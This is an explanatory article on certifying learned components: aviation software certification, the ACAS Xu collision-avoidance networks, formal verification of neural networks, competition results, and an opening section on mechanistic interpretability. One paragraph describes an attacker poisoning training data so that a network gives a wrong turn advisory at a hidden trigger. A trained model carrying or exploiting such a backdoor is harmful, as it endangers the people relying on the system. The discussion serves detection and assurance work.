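# Guaranteeing comprehensibility and other trustworthiness properties of machine-learning components

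## What it means to guarantee a property of a learned component

A machine-learning component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger engineered system, such as a network that steers a drone or a language model that writes code inside a software agent. Its developers choose a mathematical form with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs fit the data. Before anyone relies on such a component, buyers, regulators and developers want guarantees about it, such as that a small change in the input will not flip the answer, or that a competent person can work out how the component reaches its outputs. Aviation and some other industries have given guarantees of this kind for ordinary software for decades, but their methods rely on a person having written the program and being able to account for each line, which is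 not true of a trained network.

### A hand-written program and a network for the same job

Every large passenger and cargo aircraft carries the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend when one comes too close. Engineers wrote its logic by hand as a large collection of rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the main steps. The program extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, an alert is due, and the program models a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g. It picks the direction that gives more separation, and then the gentlest rate that gives enough.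 A typical rule is a few short lines that set a flag if the altitude difference and the projected vertical miss distance are both below the same threshold. Someone who knows the abbreviations can read that rule, state its purpose and look for encounters in which it goes wrong.

A newer family of systems, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of scores computed from a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can give turn advisories. It describes an encounter with seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table holds a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) for each of 120 million combinations of these quantities. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much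 for older certified avionics, where something under 120 megabytes would fit. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table.

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple step. A unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. Julian and colleagues used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ thus computes

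h = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

and h is the unit's activation on that input. Layers of units feed one another. The final design has 45 small networks, one for each pairing of previous advisory and vertical timing. Each takes the remaining five quantities, passes them through six layers of 45 units, and ends in five scores, of which the highest decides the advisory. Training begins with random weights, measures how far the network's scores fall from the table's, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, many thousands of times. A large language model consists of similar parts in another arrangement, with billions of weights.

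One of these collision-avoidance networks consists of about 11,000 decimal numbers. The networks work well on average. In ten million simulated encounters, they had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, nearly the same as the table's 1.47. But Julian and colleagues point out that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state, and a later comparison supports them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five networks from a widely used public set with the table, state by state. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 percent of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but on 57 to 70 percent of those where it calls for a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent agreement on turns for a single larger network, so differences between networks, or between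 versions of the table, may explain part of the gap.

The hand-written program is less readable than its individual rules suggest. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) notes that TCAS contains heuristic rules whose justification nobody can now recover. In Rosenkrans's *ACAS X* (2014), Michael Castle, a systems engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said, "A small set of people really understand the pseudocode". But unlike the network, the program has a structure that a certification process can use.

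### How conventional certification works

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as a procedure by which a third party gives written assurance that a product conforms to specified requirements. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which came out in December 2011 and replaced a version that had been in use for about two decades (Holloway, *Making the Implicit Explicit*). It requires developers to meet more objectives when a software failure would be more dangerous. If a failure could be catastrophic, they must meet 71 objectives, 33 of them with checks by people independent of the development team. If a failure would be minor, they must meet 26 (Rushby, 2017, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*).

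The process starts from written requirements, which engineers refine into a design and then into code, recording the links between them in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links forward to confirm that some piece of code implements each requirement, and backward to find which requirement each line of code serves. A line that serves none has to be removed or explained. This traceability gives grounds for believing that the program does what it should and nothing else.

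Testing supplies the other half. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a compromise that stops short of trying every combination of conditions. It demands, among other things, a demonstration that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. NASA's software engineering handbook illustrates it with a function that aborts if the vehicle is off course, or if someone has commanded an abort and the command is valid. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

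| Test | Off course | Abort commanded | Command valid | Program aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether anyone commanded an abort, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the validity of the command, and tests 2 and 4 isolate the course. The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision that joins ten conditions with "and" needs eleven tests instead of 1,024. The reasoning behind the rule, as Hayhurst and Veerhusen explain in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, is that a program is unlikely to contain unintended functions if it passes every requirement-based test and those tests have exercised all the code.

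Rushby wrote in 2017 that investigators had traced no aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development, though flawed specifications had been implicated in some. He added that nobody has a good explanation of why the objectives are effective or how the committees chose them. Conventional certification therefore rests partly on its record, which does not automatically carry over to software made in a different way.

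### Why it fails for learned weights

With a learned component, traceability is lost first. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, observe that a trained network is one long arithmetic expression whose weights and biases nobody can link to any functional requirement. An experiment by Julian and colleagues, who deleted the smallest weights from their large network a few at a time to speed it up, illustrates the difficulty. The resulting changes in advice were scattered across the input space rather than clustered in one kind of encounter, because a weight in an early layer feeds into everything after it. A reviewer who asks what a particular weight is for can be told only that it contributes a little to nearly everything.

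Test coverage works no better, though its failure is less obvious. The code that runs a ReLU network is a short loop of multiplications and additions with essentially one decision, whether a sum is positive. A single encounter will normally produce both outcomes, so a handful of tests can satisfy MC/DC. But the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, which MC/DC treats as data. One could instead measure how many patterns of active and zero units the tests cover, but 270 units allow up to 2²⁷⁰ patterns, and no test campaign will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

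The collision-avoidance network has a table that supplies a reference answer at 120 million points, but most learned components have no comparable requirement. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a camera system that must recognise runways. No text can describe every way a runway may look under all weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers collect millions of images and trust that the images will complete the requirement. Tambon and colleagues note more generally that programmers used to write the rules deductively, whereas training infers them from examples, so a specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well. The old argument against unintended functions relied on complete requirements and traceable code, and it no longer holds when examples and weights replace them. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports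 that regulators in the US and Europe are still working out how their existing principles apply.

### The properties people want

The word "trustworthy" covers several properties, and they are not all properties of the same thing.

Robustness is a property of a component's input-output function, regardless of how the component computes it. The most studied version is local robustness, which means that every input x′ within a small distance ε of a given input x gets the same answer as x. It cannot hold everywhere, because a network that advises a left turn in some encounters and a right turn in others must switch somewhere, and near that boundary some tiny change will flip the advice. Claims of local robustness therefore concern chosen inputs or regions.

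Fairness is also usually a property of the input-output function, but it depends on the population of people the function is applied to, since most formal definitions compare outcomes or error rates between groups. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Good overall accuracy gives little assurance that the software's predictions do not discriminate by race.

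Privacy concerns what someone holding the model could learn about the people in its training data. The standard formal version, differential privacy, limits how much the probabilities of different training results can change if the developers leave out one person's record. It depends on how the model was trained, so one of two networks with identical weights can satisfy it while the other doesn't, if different procedures produced them.

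The absence of hidden behaviour is harder to classify. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the training data so that the collision-avoidance network outputs a wrong turn at one particular combination of speeds. Strictly, this is a fact about the input-output function, and checking every input would reveal it. But nobody can check every input to a sizeable component, and the buyer does not know what to look for. In practice, people seek evidence in the internals (does the network contain machinery for such a response?) or in the training history (who supplied the data?).

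Comprehensibility is the degree to which a person can understand how a component produces its outputs, well enough to predict them or find the component's faults. It depends on both the model and the person.

### Senses of comprehensibility

Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three senses of the term. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For example, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution for a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, but not for deep networks in general.

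Each sense has its difficulties. "Reasonable time" is subjective, and Lipton argued that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact network. He also noted that simulatability can refer to either the size of the whole model or the work needed to compute one answer. In the aircraft case, Boniol and colleagues converted the five ACAS Xu turn tables, without approximation, into diagrams of yes-or-no questions, which came to about 1.5 million lines of C. Following one path through a diagram takes about thirty questions, which a patient person could do by hand, but nobody could hold the whole program in mind. A computer can still check a property of the whole program exactly, so a component may be easy to verify but too large for a person to understand.

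Decomposability can also mislead readers who understand a model's individual weights. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency. A reader who takes a positive weight at face value could wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk of flu.

The three terms are still used, but not always with the same meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still calls interpretability ill-defined, applies "algorithmic transparency" to the calculation from input to output, whereas Lipton applied it to training.

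An older tradition tests whether people can learn from a model instead of arguing over what the model looks like. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises three grades of machine learning that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions with data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches it to people, who then perform better than they could by studying the data alone. Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong learning experimentally in 2018, using inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. Their participants could not reliably infer a relational concept from the training examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given the learned rule.

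The same work produced a definition that *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) sets out. The comprehensibility of a program P for a human population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, use it to classify new material. To find out whether an explanation helps, experimenters compare two groups:

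benefit = mean score of people who studied the machine's explanation − mean score of people who studied only the examples

Machine-learned rules can make people worse at a task. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used such rules to help teach people simple two-player games. People played significantly better when the rules fitted within their cognitive limits, but those given rules that exceeded these limits played worse than people who had learned unaided.

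A machine's rating of an explanation also cannot replace a test on people. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to explain a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Other language models rated explanations generated this way above the hand-written templates of earlier studies. In the human trial, however, the generated explanations gave no advantage over self-study, while short explanations by experts helped the participants who had started out stronger. The paper describes the trial as exploratory, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

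Comprehensibility differs from the other properties on the list because it depends on the reader's background. Two engineers who disagree about whether a network is locally robust at some input can settle the matter by calculation, whatever their backgrounds. In aviation alone, Vidot and colleagues count four audiences for an explanation: the designer, the authorities, the pilot and the accident investigator. An explanation that satisfies one may be useless to another. A guarantee of comprehensibility therefore has to specify the readers, the time they get and the task they must then perform, and it has to be supported by evidence from people.

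### Three strengths of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that, for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) satisfies a property P. For example, a proof could show that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" for any encounter within a stated range of distances and angles. The proof does not cover inputs outside X.

A statistical bound is weaker, since it tolerates some failures and some chance of being wrong. Vidot and colleagues give the usual form:

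Pr( |r − r̂| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here r is the component's true error rate over all the inputs it could receive, r̂ is the rate measured on a sample, ε is the margin, and δ is the probability that the sample was misleading. A larger sample shrinks the margin. The formula holds only if the sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the component receives in use.

A reasoned argument is the loosest of the three, and regulators rely on it most often. Its developed form is the assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The author breaks a top claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. Reviewers then look for what Rushby calls defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail, such as tests run on a different version of the software. Proofs and statistical bounds can serve as evidence in such a case. Argument is unavoidable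 when the acceptable probability of failure is extremely low. US guidance for catastrophic failures mentions a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, while Rushby estimates that flight tests before certification might supply a thousand flights.

A guarantee of any strength comes as a certificate, which is evidence that a stated component meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. A specification states the required property precisely enough for someone to check, and for many properties writing one is itself an unsolved problem. The assumptions deserve as much attention as the result. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the collision-avoidance networks together with the motion of the aircraft. The component was an early prototype, the specification was that the aircraft do not collide, and the evidence was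 a search that worked backwards from collision states. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that flies straight. The networks failed even under these assumptions. If they had passed, the certificate would have covered only encounters that met the assumptions, which excludes any with an intruder that turns.

Rushby lists four things that must be true of a trustworthy system: the requirements match what the customer intends, the assumptions describe the world correctly, the specification satisfies the requirements, and the implementation satisfies the specification. A certificate for a component addresses only the last, so the other three need separate support.

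Researchers and regulators hold six main views on how to guarantee properties of learned components. Advocates of proof use a verifier to show that the trained network meets its specification on every input in a stated set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to reverse-engineer the weights into steps that a person can follow, and to base guarantees on that understanding. Others would train only models that are comprehensible by design. Those who favour statistical bounds test the component on sampled inputs to bound its failure rate, without examining its internals. Many safety engineers rely on a disciplined development process and a surrounding system that can monitor or override the component. Sceptics argue that no method can give a general guarantee for learned components, even if it succeeds on narrow ones.

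## The case for proof: verifying a trained network mathematically

Researchers in network verification try to prove by calculation that a trained network has a stated property, which is the strongest kind of guarantee. Such a proof also covers the infinitely many inputs that no test will try. It doesn't require anyone to understand what the weights do, and it holds regardless of how often each input comes up in use. If the property is false, the same calculation can produce an input that violates it, which developers can use to repair the network.

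The problem has a short formal statement. Let X be a set of inputs, f the network and B a set of forbidden outputs. The property holds if

there is no x in X with f(x) in B.

In the collision-avoidance example, B contains every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" wins. For local robustness around an image x₀ of class c, X contains every image that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value, and B contains every output in which some other class scores at least as high as c. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

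Collision avoidance became the field's standard test case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units. They checked 42 of the networks and proved that none ever outputs "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. Another network should have output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The verifier found an encounter in which the network output neither, contradicting the table it was meant to imitate.

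Some faults escape even a deliberate search. Testers often search with an attack, an algorithm that repeatedly nudges a given input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while answering correctly nearby, and discarded every planted fault that a strong attack could find. The field's annual competition now includes networks built on the same idea. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a baseline tool with a standard attack found no counterexamples on these networks, while the winning verifier found 45.

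### Bounds, relaxations and case splits

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how a verifier works. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and let the forbidden outputs be those above 1.5. The output is simply the size of x without its sign, so it never exceeds 1 and the property is true. The verifier has to establish this from the weights.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Since x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Their sum therefore lies in [0, 2], and the attempted proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5. The range is correct but too wide, because the calculation treats the two units as independent when they can never both be large.

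Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes this. If x lies in [0, 1], then −x is never positive, so ReLU(−x) is 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], the units swap roles and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every input and neither allows an output above 1.5, so the property holds.

Linear relaxation is a tighter form of bound propagation that keeps track of how the units depend on the input. The verifier encloses each undecided unit, meaning one whose input can be either positive or negative, between straight lines. If the unit's input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), then

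αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two, x cancels and y ≤ 1 follows without any split.

Relaxation is not always enough. Take t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) on the same inputs. Its graph is a small tent that peaks at 0.5, so a limit of 0.6 is true. The upper line for the first unit and the best lower line for the second, with α = 1/4, give

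t ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75

which is too high to prove the limit. A split at x = 0 again settles the matter. On the left both units are 0, so t is 0. On the right the first unit equals x exactly, and α = 1/2 gives t ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Most leading verifiers alternate between these two steps, a scheme called branch-and-bound. According to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), the verifier computes bounds, splits the problem if they are too loose, and tightens the bounds again inside each part to keep the tree of cases from growing too fast. It can drop a branch as soon as the bounds there exclude every forbidden output. With five inputs, as in collision avoidance, it makes sense to split the input ranges. An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on a unit instead, with one case where the unit's input is positive and one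 where it is not. The name of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, reflects both steps. The α refers to the slopes it tunes by gradient ascent, and the β to the component that carries the constraints from earlier splits into the bounds.

Reluplex, the verifier built by Katz and colleagues, works differently, but *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) shows that it fits the same scheme. Reluplex assigns a value to every unit and temporarily lets some values violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one by one, which may create new ones elsewhere. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) identifies this delay as the key idea, since solvers that considered both states of every unit from the start could not handle large networks.

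### Why the cost can explode

Once a verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly determine whether the property holds. But n undecided units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Katz and colleagues showed that this cost is not just a defect of current methods. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, by turning a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each with three entries. An entry is a yes-or-no variable or its negation, and the task is to find values that make at least one entry in every clause true. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, one ReLU can check a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

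1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This equals 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A negated variable is entered as 1 − x. The network adds the results for all m clauses, and the forbidden output is a total of m. Further units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Any counterexample is then a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and computer scientists have searched for such a method for decades without success.

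The hardness result concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to verify are often easier. In the collision-avoidance experiments, splitting on about 10 percent of the units often settled all the others. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that NP-hard problems need not be intractable in practice. Better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for mixed-integer linear programs, a general format that can also express ReLU verification, between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 random 3-SAT problems, which had up to 100 variables and were rewritten as networks in much the way just described.

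In practice, the proof still means that nobody can promise a verifier will finish on a given network, and that small changes to the network or the property can make an easy problem infeasible to solve.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each pairing one network with one property. Whoever proposes the benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, which is under two minutes for most. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the previous round had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track. In 2026 there were thirteen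 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, plus 245 instances in an extended track.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the regular instances, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Most of those proofs probably needed case splits. SuperSimple, the baseline tool mentioned above, tries an attack and then bound propagation with linear relaxation, but never splits, and it proved 544 properties.

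The overall percentage hides large differences between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | What may vary | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers that encode a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | five quantities that describe an encounter | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | every pixel value, by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
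| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | every pixel value | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | every pixel value | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | from a single pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance results show how much verification tools have improved. In 2017, Reluplex proved one property on 41 of the 45 networks, taking more than two and a half hours per network on average, and ran out of time on the other four. It also failed to settle a property about strong turns at large vertical separation. The 2026 benchmark uses the same ten properties with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three tools solved every instance.

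The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is nearly two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, yet the winner solved all of its instances, probably because its input sets are narrow. If only one pixel may change, or every pixel may change very slightly, most units stay on or stay off across the whole set, so the verifier has few to split. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain operations that do not break down into a few straight pieces as a ReLU does. Their designers made the ones in the benchmark narrow and only two or three layers deep so that verifiers might be able to handle them.

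The percentages depend on the choice of instances. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes every image that a basic bound method could verify, so 62 percent is a result on the harder cases. It also excludes images for which an attack found a counterexample. Selection can also raise the percentages. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track, and the small sentence classifiers make up almost a third of all instances. Without them, the winner's share falls from 94 to 91 percent. For the traffic signs, all 36 of the winner's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of those networks robust around any test image.

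A proof may also cover only part of a system. In the sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer then sorts them. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but not rewordings whose numbers fall outside it. Conversely, a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. No tool verified the language model itself. Models with billions of weights are more than ten thousand times the size of the vision transformers in the table, which is one obstacle to "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to extend proofs to whole AI systems.

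The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 regular instances and gave no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines most of the known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. Vibecheck beat all but one of the established tools, which had years of specialist work behind them. If an AI agent can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, a shortage of verification engineers should hold the field back much less than it used to, although the problem still requires as much computation in the worst case.

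### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces both the usual error at each example and an upper bound on the error over a whole neighbourhood of that example, usually computed with interval arithmetic. This favours networks on which loose bounds are good enough. It would penalise a network like the two-unit example, where interval arithmetic gives 2 but the true maximum is 1, even though the network's outputs are fine.

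One of the 2026 benchmarks comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained in this way. They reached the state of the art for certified networks. For each one, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved that no permitted change to the pixels alters the answer:

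| Images and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

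Networks trained for this guarantee are less accurate. A change of 8/255 in a pixel's brightness is hard to see, but the networks trained to withstand it classify only 57 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 84 percent for those trained to withstand 2/255. The verifier could certify only about a third of the images for the larger change. A buyer who needs an accurate image classifier would be unlikely to accept these figures. At present, accurate vision networks come with little proof, and getting more means accepting lower accuracy.

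Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out, which comes to about 35 days of computing without an answer. Timeouts can also make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. On CIFAR-10 with a permitted change of 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but more than twice as many undecided images. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 percent and the normal network's to 72.6 percent. The wide network may therefore be more robust, but this could not be determined using a state-of-the-art verifier with a limit of 15 minutes per image.

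Statistical methods such as randomised smoothing avoid this cost, in exchange for a weaker guarantee.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large and complicated program, and some kinds of bug make its proofs unreliable. Zhou and colleagues planted hidden counterexamples in networks to test for such bugs. Any verifier that reports one of those networks as robust must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in three of the best-known tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

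In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result. The winner and a tool called CORA had 1 each, SobolBox had 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer partly blamed its poor result on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A bad counterexample wastes an engineer's time, but anyone can expose it by running the network, so it is less serious than a false proof, which could put an unsafe component into service.

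False proofs are also much harder to catch. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best tool managed 123. Under the competition's rules, a proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed the images on which attacks succeed. ACT therefore received full marks. There is reason to doubt the result. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and Marabou reported the same perfect score on the vision transformers in 2023, but Zhou and colleagues note that Marabou's result was later found to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Until someone finds a counterexample or checks the proofs, nobody can say whether ACT's result is correct.

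Advocates of verification answer that the verifier should output a proof with its verdict, so that a much smaller program can check it. The two-unit example shows what such a proof looks like. In the branch where x is at least 0, the network reduces to y = x. A counterexample would need x ≤ 1 and y > 1.5. Adding these up gives 1.5 < 1, which is impossible, so the branch contains no counterexample. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever linear constraints have no common solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction like this one. The verifier records the weights for each branch, and the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the branches cover every case.

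Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for Marabou. A bug can still make Marabou fail, but the checker should reject a false proof. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that each proof-producing system works only with its own verifier, so it cannot check most other tools. The proofs can also be very long, because a full proof has to close every branch, and Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for a single property of the collision-avoidance networks. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

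### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Even a checked proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact numbers, whereas real computers round. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. A graphics processor may add a unit's inputs in a different order from an ordinary processor, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on the two machines.

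The rounding affects verifiers as well as networks. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one millionth, but they acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that verifiers that are sound in theory may miss some outputs that a deployed network can produce, and that every verifier its authors knew of had this weakness. Some developers have since addressed part of the problem. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for rounded arithmetic on ordinary processors, though the tool, which came third in 2026, also uses graphics processors for larger networks.

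The competition has faced the same difficulty in judging counterexamples. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues accept that results very close to the boundary may still change with the details of the computation.

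For most components these discrepancies are tiny, and a developer can allow for them by proving the property with some margin to spare. But the margin has to exceed the largest rounding error possible on the machine that runs the network, which someone has to establish. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead treats the network as an ordinary C program, rounding included. Its benchmark has 912 problems for general software verifiers, and the largest network has 170,000 parameters, about eight hundred times fewer than VGG-16. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, any practical solution will probably need strong assumptions about where the network runs, such as a machine that always performs the same operations in the same order. A certificate would then cover the network only on that hardware and with that software, and an update to either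 could invalidate it.

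## The case for reverse-engineering: understanding a trained network in full

A verifier proves one property at a time, and only properties that someone has specified. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to answer many questions at once. They treat a trained network as a mechanism that carries out a procedure nobody designed, and they try to recover that procedure from the network's weights and internal activity. Someone who knew the procedure could predict the network's behavior on untested inputs and might notice faults that no specification mentions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the underlying assumption that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

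Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in April 2025 that developers who do not understand a model's internal mechanisms cannot meaningfully predict unwanted behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes that mathematicians and physicists can nearly always explain a surprising experimental result with calculations that agree with the experiment. His examples are simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table and a search algorithm succeeding far more often than expected. They cannot explain a language model's behaviour in this way. Christiano can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves maths problems drawn from a simple random family, but he cannot predict the rate from how the model works. For the same reason, nobody knows which change in the inputs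 would make the model stop working.

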